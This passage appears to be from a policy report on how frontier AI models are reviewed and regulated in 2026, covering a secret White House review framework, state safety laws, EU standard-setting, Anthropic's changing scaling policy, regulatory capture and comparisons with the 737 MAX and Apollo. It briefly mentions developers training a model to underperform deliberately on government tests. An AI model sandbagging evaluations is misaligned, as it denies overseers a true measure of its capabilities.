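On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and started with 20 partners. Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

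CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

The official's statement may have been correct about Executive Order 14409, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary. But refusing the request would have been a considerable risk for OpenAI, because two weeks earlier the government had forced a rival's best models offline at 90 minutes' notice. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

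### The unpublished framework

The White House said that it finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. On 4 August it went through the text with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It did not plan to publish the text.

Reports differ on who had seen the framework before that meeting. Semafor wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, also mentioned edits that the three companies submitted jointly.

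These accounts are compatible if Semafor's sources meant the finished text. Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* says the companies came to review that version. Most likely, the three companies commented on a draft before the deadline and saw the final version at the meeting. They had been involved for months by then. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that in late April White House officials briefed the companies' executives on early plans for the executive order. A briefing on 19 May also included a start-up, Reflection AI.

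Outsiders know about the framework's contents mainly from unnamed people. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Employees' access would also be limited. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict the internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals had ignored.

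Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. A nearly finished model is the best guide to what customers will get. But by that stage a company may already have planned its launch, and some problems would take longer than 30 days to fix.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, including the best Chinese ones, though their developers would be unlikely to volunteer them for review by American intelligence officials anyway. It also leaves out American open models. Testing these before release is especially valuable because their developers can't recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours.

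Smaller developers have several complaints. Companies that the White House didn't invite to the meeting don't know the rules. Those that make open models are unsure whether they can submit one, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. This is a serious concern for developers that sell to banks or hospitals, whose managers may have to justify their choice of supplier. However, a company outside the framework avoids the work and delay of a review, which could help it catch up with the leaders.

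The secrecy has drawn criticism from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objected to what he called a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", as quoted in Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A White House official told Axios that the government doesn't have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified.

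### One agency as rule-maker and judge

The threshold would stay secret even if the framework were published, and the NSA has great influence over both where it is set and which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, argues that this secrecy makes the process less credible because no outside expert can catch mistakes. The NSA formally shares the job of developing the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, but the NSA's director makes the final decision.

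The benchmark could misjudge models if its hardest problems happened to resemble exercises that one developer used in training. That developer's model would score too high, while a rival's model that was better at real attacks might stay below the threshold. The people who wrote the benchmark would have trouble noticing this, particularly if nobody else had seen the questions.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors, such as the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the work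 an organisation does. A water company, for example, could then check whether it qualified for early access.

Liu's proposal would make the assessors independent of the developers but not of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and already employs these centres as contractors. The assessors would probably be good at finding technical errors but more reluctant to say that the NSA had set the threshold wrongly. Another round of assessment could also take up much of a 30-day review. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, would go further and put a civilian agency in charge.

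Governments have reasonable grounds to keep some details of these tests secret. A realistic hacking test may include software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Developers who knew the questions could also train a model to do well on them, or deliberately badly. A foreign government might learn something about America's cyber capabilities even from the exact threshold. But none of these reasons justifies hiding which agencies conduct a review, how a developer can dispute the result, or how a hospital can become a trusted partner.

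### CAISSI's independence

In May 2026, CAISI was the developers' main point of contact in the government. The June executive order did not mention CAISI and required the lead agencies only to consult the Commerce Department through NIST. CAISI still tested GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's safeguards that summer, but it stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

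The centre, now called CAISSI, has since moved closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

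In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The October and November reports may well describe the same change, although moving three people to a new office is more formal than asking officials to report to it informally.

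Critics worry that officials will soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Political pressure could also make the findings harsher. The administration has fought Anthropic in court, and testers who answer to the White House might find it awkward to report that the company's next model was safe. Some people see an advantage in the new arrangement, because a centre with the president's attention might get more money, which it needs.

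Publishing results would make interference of either kind harder to hide. The Associated Press contrasts CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. CAISI could publish which models it had tested, how much time and access its staff had, and whether the developer released the model with a serious problem unfixed, even though it couldn't safely publish everything it learns about a model's hacking abilities.

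## How private companies come to set the standards

The White House has not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, and most of the standards that are public began with the developers. Companies wrote the first safety frameworks, and three American states then required such frameworks. Companies also helped draft the European Union's code for general-purpose models, sent staff to the committees that write technical standards, and designed the tests for their own products. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed the conditions under which a government could block a model.

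### State laws built on company frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example.

The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describe frontier AI frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had already established, but add that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. SB 53 therefore requires every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with one.

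The legislature set several numbers itself. Besides the threshold of 10^26 operations, it defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But it left each company to decide how capable a model must be before it poses a catastrophic risk. The company must describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge this, and the safeguards it applies as a result.

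Suppose two companies test their models on the same 100 problems in laboratory planning. One company's framework requires extra safeguards once a model solves 50 of them, and the other's once a model solves 80. A model that solves 65 would need the safeguards at the first company but not at the second, and both companies would be obeying the law.

New York and Illinois also left this choice with the developer. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's wording on thresholds. So does the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which preceded final passage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts as a common regulatory template.

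| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Required outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028, by an auditor the developer hires |
| Who can revise the rules | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The legislature, though a state office can add reporting duties | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's emergency agency |
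| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer breaks its own framework. The act also creates an office that can write regulations. That office could probably make a company explain its thresholds better, but it probably could not impose thresholds itself.

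Illinois goes furthest in checking whether developers comply. Its act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent third party to audit each large developer's compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the engrossed text, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor can catch a company that ignores its own framework, but both companies in the example above could pass because the audit only checks compliance.

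Earlier versions of these laws gave public bodies more power. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, drafts of the act would have let the attorney general change key definitions by regulation, whereas the final text lets the Department of Technology only recommend changes. SB 1047, a broader bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. Under amendments from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027 and required developers to get outside audits starting in 2028.

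In New York, the governor approved a weaker text than the legislature had passed. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The amended text does not require a yearly independent audit, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed one among the act's requirements.

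### Helping to draft the EU's code

The European Union wrote its rules in a different order, first placing duties on developers of general-purpose models in its AI Act and then spelling out how to meet them in a code of practice. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies, while one that doesn't must show this another way. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 13 experts to lead the drafting, which began in September 2024. About 1,000 participants could comment, according to Euronews (2025).

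Developers could comment on the code and also discuss it directly with the people leading the drafting. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced separate workshops for these discussions because the code applied mainly to the developers. The workshops informed each round of drafting.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, concluded in April 2025 that technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" and weakened the rules on advanced AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta attacked the second draft of the EU's AI code of practice as "regulatory overreach". *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) then claimed that the Commission had given a few leading American companies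 privileged access as drafting neared its end.

The extra meetings are fairly easy to defend, because only a developer can tell the drafters whether a proposed test would take its engineers two weeks or six months, and nobody can settle such a detail in a meeting of 1,000 people. But a developer can also use the extra meetings to argue that the test is unnecessary, with no independent expert or consumer group there to disagree.

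IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, as saying that model providers had "obtained important concessions" in the final code. He added that lawmakers had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. Benifei was not neutral, since he had pressed for a strong code. But Meta refused to sign the finished text in July 2025, which suggests the industry did not get everything it wanted. The code looks like a compromise in which the developers had more time with the drafters than anyone else. Under its safety chapter, each developer also defines its own risk tiers, although the Commission's AI Office supervises the result.

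### Filling the technical committees

Private bodies have more formal power over another part of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those used in education, hiring or critical infrastructure. For example, the act requires the makers of these systems to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, but leaves much of what that means in practice to technical standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the Commission has approved a standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the matching requirements. These standards don't govern frontier models directly, but they will affect many products built on those models.

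JTC 21 does not publish its member list. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) used social media and other online sources to identify 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four each at Microsoft and IBM.

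This count is rough, because a consultant who advertises committee work on LinkedIn is easier to find than an official who doesn't. It is also incomplete, since the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. But the Commission has acknowledged that industry supplies most of the participants.

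The rules favour large companies in other ways. Members join through national standards bodies, which usually charge fees. A multinational with offices in seven countries can therefore place employees in seven delegations. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had all supported the same view and turned out to share a line manager. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent a long time in standard-setting, said drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape the text from the start.

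The European Commission defended its oversight in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It said that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and that about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to approve a standard, which then has no special legal effect, but it can't dictate the technical content. Officials can check whether a draft fits the law, but because the Commission holds no documents showing which organisations the experts work for, they will find it harder to notice if five apparently independent comments came from one company.

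The Commission also argues that technical standards need technical experts, and that civil society has a larger role in this committee than in those for other safety laws. The need for expertise is a good reason to have engineers decide how a system should record its errors, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much bias is acceptable in a system that ranks job applicants. Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw propose that the Commission itself preside over standards for politically disputed digital products, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission would then need many more specialists, but voters would know who was responsible for the standards.

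### Designing the tests

A threshold is of little use until someone decides how to measure a model against it. Developers generally make that decision too, and a lot can depend on it, as the revisions recorded in Anthropic's policy show.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for it to be practical to have the board approve them beforehand. It also extended one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six. Both changes make sense because tests can go out of date, but they also make it harder for an outsider to say that a model has failed.

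Anthropic later changed a threshold itself. Until February 2026, one threshold was a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The company then replaced this threshold and a higher one with a single test of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had already interpreted the higher threshold this way, so the change removed the lower one.

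The new threshold is hard to measure. Suppose a company's research moves twice as fast after it starts using a new model, but the company has also doubled its supply of chips and hired 500 engineers. Somebody has to estimate how much of the gain came from the model, and a small change in that estimate could determine whether the threshold applies.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board's approval is required only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits important information. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will, for now, be "grading its own homework".

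Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had arrived by the time the studies finished. Outside testers would face the same uncertainty, though government testers would not have a product launch that depended on the result.

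### When the author changes the standard

Under Anthropic's original policy, if a model reached a certain level of capability, the company had to put stronger safeguards in place before going further. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't make a model safe enough, whatever its competitors did. The company removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

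Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act when a model came close to one. Federal politics had shifted towards competitiveness. And a single company probably could not provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from a determined attack by a leading state.

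Its main argument, though, was that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. A company that must pause when it declares that a threshold has been crossed has a reason not to declare it.

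The new policy keeps Anthropic's existing safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons. It also keeps two promises to delay. Anthropic will wait if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also wait if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise would apply if even one careless competitor were close behind, which is the kind of race that worries people most.

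The old commitment was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote in the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many outsiders still felt that the company had broken its word, thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. They also valued its new risk reports, which cover some models that only its staff can use, but still worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

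State law would not have prevented the change. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company that expects to break a promise can therefore amend it first. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate document, so it can revise its voluntary policy without necessarily changing the document that California can enforce. By the end of May, Anthropic's version list showed three more revisions.

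The policy did influence Anthropic while it was in force. To comply with it, the company developed classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Some competitors then built similar classifiers. These measures cost money but did not threaten the company's position. A promise that a company can withdraw is least dependable when keeping it would do the company serious harm. Pausing might have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers, and the company withdrew its promise to pause before it had to act on it.

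### Proposing the legal threshold

If no company can stop alone, a law that binds all of them is the obvious remedy. Williams and Freund criticised Anthropic for doing too little to get such a law passed. In June 2026 Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that governments should have unsafe releases "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model.

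Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and the spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with hardly any revenue.

Under Anthropic's proposal, covered developers would test for dangers involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publicly review it. Anthropic also suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. Random assignment would be stricter than Illinois's law,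 which lets developers choose their auditors.

On blocking models, the framework offers options. In one, a government agency could act on any of these grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

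The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

An important optional limit, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would let the agency act only on the listed grounds and not on its own assessment of the risk. Suppose a developer and its evaluator both conclude that a model is safe, and government scientists then discover that it can help a novice make a dangerous virus. The agency could not block the model on that basis alone, and would first have to show that something was wrong with the evaluator or the evaluation.

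Anthropic's fear was reasonable, since two days after it published the framework, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the government's own judgment. Legislators could address it in other ways the framework lists, such as making the agency go to court or giving developers a quick appeal. The limit on permitted grounds would matter less if a government agency eventually did the evaluations itself, which Anthropic says would be ideal, because that agency's findings would then be among those grounds.

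The framework sets no numerical threshold for "significant risk". Unless a legislature set one, the evaluators would largely decide where it lay. Few organisations can yet do such evaluations, and Anthropic admits that a mature group of evaluators does not exist. Its proposal is stricter than current law and would bind Anthropic itself, but it would still leave much of the most important judgment to people outside the government.

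### Capture and private rule-making

In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. If a rule saves one company $50 million and costs 50 million people a dollar each, the company has good reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly any of those people will spend time fighting it. Stigler tested the idea on American states' truck weight limits from the early 1930s, and found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where trucks competed less with the railways.

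Stigler expected established companies to seek rules that kept newcomers out. The AI laws fit this prediction poorly, because their heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. His theory fits the drafting history better, because the provisions dropped from the California and New York bills included rule-making powers and an audit that large developers would have faced.

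That is evidence of influence, but capture is a stronger charge. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone alleging capture should show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately helped cause the shift. New York's law meets much of this test, since the text became weaker after the industry pressed for changes. Whether the public lost out is more debatable, because matching California's rules also saved companies from having to follow two different sets.

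*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, examines the private international bodies that governments leave to set accounting rules and product standards. They found that these bodies' decisions depend on more than technical merit. Some companies gain from a standard, while others have to redesign their products. The winners tend to be those that hear about a proposal early and can present a united position. European firms did well in product standards because each country had one main standards body to represent them, whereas American firms had to work through many competing organisations.

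This account explains JTC 21 rather well, since American multinationals have got round their old disadvantage by joining through their European offices. It also helps to explain the state laws. Anthropic published its framework two years before California acted, and by then a dozen companies had similar documents and staff who knew how to write them. Legislators who wanted a quick and workable law could use those documents as a model. The companies' approach could therefore become law without any official betraying the public.

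### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Governments have long let companies do some of the work of checking compliance with standards, as well as drafting them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose approach Anthropic's proposal resembles, appoints employees of aircraft manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work during the development of the 737 MAX, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them.

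The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to lift the nose in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could set it off.

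The FAA first kept the review of the flight controls for itself and later delegated it to Boeing. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change to MCAS. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

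Boeing had a commercial reason to treat the software as a minor addition. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. The Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA also felt some of this commercial pressure. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a House of Representatives committee, cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure".

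In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push a Lion Air plane's nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in much the same way the following March. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Delegation was only part of the cause. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a software fix. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on one. That was the regulator's own mistake, and more government inspectors would not necessarily have prevented it.

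Congress kept delegation but tightened it. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with them. Keeping delegation was probably sensible, because manufacturers had helped to check their own aircraft for decades while flying became very safe.

The FAA was in a much stronger position than any AI regulator is now. It had detailed public rules on what makes an aircraft safe, it could refuse to certify one, and it eventually grounded the MAX for 20 months. Even so, most of the people responsible for approving the aircraft lost track of a change to one piece of software. A frontier developer can change a model's behaviour by retraining it several times a year, while an auditor in Illinois will have to report only once a year. Developers also choose the thresholds, which Boeing's employees could not do.

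### When companies should write the rules

Developers can fairly answer that nobody else would have written these standards in time. Anthropic adopted its policy when chatbots could do little harm, and its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons were running four months before California's governor signed SB 53. Amodei complains that legislation "moves very slowly", and California would have to pass another act just to change its threshold of 10^26 operations. A legislature that tried to specify a classifier's design in 2023 would almost certainly have chosen an obsolete one.

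The evidence therefore supports letting companies choose their methods when outsiders can measure the results. An independent laboratory can try 1,000 known jailbreaks on a classifier and count how many succeed. If a developer finds a cheaper way to stop them, the public loses nothing by letting the developer use it. A rival with a better method can show that it is better on the same test.

Speed is less of an advantage when a company wants to loosen a rule. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and the first dropped the commitment to pause. The 2016 change to MCAS also shows how engineers can work too fast for their supervisors to keep up.

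Developers' expertise also has limits. An engineer may know exactly how a classifier works and still have no special insight into whether the public should accept a one-in-10,000 yearly chance that someone gets past it and starts a pandemic. Most of the people who would die are neither customers nor shareholders of the company. Developers also admit that, for some of the most serious dangers, they can't tell whether a model has crossed their own thresholds.

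Legislators have already made part of the decision about how much AI risk to accept, without being AI experts. California, New York and Illinois all define a catastrophe as 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. None of them limits how likely a catastrophe may become before a developer has to stop, so each company still decides that for itself.

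## How far the Apollo model fits AI

Frontier developers largely decide for themselves how much risk their models may pose, whereas Apollo's contractors had to build what NASA would accept. NASA had that power because it paid for the development of Moon hardware, which had no mass market and almost no other customers. Its goal was also easy to check, and its engineers could judge the firms' work. US agencies in 2026 have hardly any of these advantages over frontier developers, though they could improve their technical competence fairly cheaply.

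### How small a customer the government is

The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the total at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Adjusting only for inflation understates the effort, because the economy was much smaller then. Dreier calculates in *A new accounting for Apollo* that a project taking the same share of the 2019 economy would have cost $641 billion.

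Apollo's cost as a yearly share of US output is easier to compare with today's spending. Chessen and Martell put it at about 0.4%. Apollo Academy's *How Much Is $646 Billion?*, a note from an investment firm unconnected with the space programme, equates $646 billion with about 2% of US output, which implies that output is now roughly $32 trillion. At 0.4% of that, a new Apollo would cost about $128 billion a year.

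Private companies already spend far more than that. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Some of the money goes on warehouses or on data centres abroad, but even if only half of it paid for AI in the United States, that half would be almost three times the cost of a new Apollo.

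Federal spending on AI contracts is small by comparison. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to them, or about $2.9 billion a year.

| Spending | Dollars a year | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| A new Apollo, at the old programme's share | $128 billion | 0.4% |
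| Capital spending by the four companies, 2026 | $730 billion | 2.3% |
| Federal AI contracts, money committed | $2.9 billion | 0.009% |

For every dollar that agencies commit to AI, the four companies invest about $250. The federal figure is rough because it leaves out contracts that involve AI but don't mention it, and the current pace is probably higher than the average. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) counted $5.6 billion over three earlier years, or about $1.9 billion a year. Even if the true figure were ten times the one in the table, it would be 4% of what the four companies invest.

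The same contracts could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, nearly all of it from the Defense Department. Spread over five years, that would be about $18 billion a year. However, most of this value depends on orders that agencies haven't placed, and much of the money will go to consultants and defence contractors instead of frontier developers.

Anthropic is one developer that depends little on the government for revenue. In March 2026 its head of public sector told a court that it expected to lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Defense Department contracts, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. The department therefore accounted for less than 1% of revenue, which was then running at more than $19 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run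 Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). At that rate, the $200 million ceiling on its two-year defence award equals little more than one day's revenue.

The government therefore can't hurt a developer much just by taking its business elsewhere. Some private customers even moved towards Anthropic during its quarrel with the Pentagon. Quartz reports that downloads of Claude rose 51% over the weekend when OpenAI announced its defence deal. The number of clients spending at least $1 million a year with Anthropic has more than doubled since February, although many would probably have come anyway.

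The government is a huge customer for other goods and services. It committed about $793 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026) by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress. Anthropic told the court that its exclusion from the military supply chain could cost it half or more of its revenue from defence contractors. Officials can use this buying power to punish a developer, but it doesn't help them specify a better model, so it is a poor substitute for the power NASA had.

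### Development costs and the mass market

NASA paid the whole $2.4 billion cost of the lunar module because nobody else wanted one, and it owned the result. US agencies can still gain rights in technology by paying for its development. But frontier developers seldom need the money. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. An agency that offered $200 million for a say in the next model's training would add less than 0.2% to what the company already has.

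An agency must therefore negotiate for each right it wants, preferably before it signs. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought an AI system for assessing disaster damage without obtaining certain data rights. Its officials then couldn't share the system's results with other federal and state agencies, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

NASA was the only buyer for Grumman's lander, so it could demand changes without Grumman having to consider other customers. If NASA had cancelled the contract, work on the lander would have stopped. A frontier developer may adapt a model for an important agency, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but it designs the underlying model for millions of other users. If the agency cancels, development continues and everyone else can still use the model, so an agency that refuses to buy a model it finds dangerous protects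 itself but not the public.

The mass market also greatly benefits taxpayers, because other customers and investors pay for development. In 2025, civilian agencies could get frontier models for a dollar or less. An agency that insisted on a purpose-built model would have more control over it but would pay far more and probably get a worse model.

### Goals that an agency can check

Kennedy's goal had a deadline, and the public could see on television whether NASA had met it. AI has no comparable goal. Many proposals for a national programme aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most human mental work, but people disagree about what would count as AGI.

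In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, suggests a more specific target, an automated researcher that achieves ten years of AI progress in one year. This target would be as hard to check as Anthropic's threshold for automated research, because extra chips and staff also speed up progress.

Agencies can set narrower goals. A department that pays disability benefits could require a system to reach the right decision in 99% of 5,000 past cases that experienced staff have checked. The department could use the result to decide whether to buy the system, but it would learn very little about whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power station.

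Slow purchasing makes even narrow goals difficult. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. By the time officials sign a contract, commercial models may routinely meet a target that looked ambitious when it was drafted. NASA's engines and spacecraft also changed during development, but NASA was paying for the changes and could approve or reject them.

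### Staff who can judge the product

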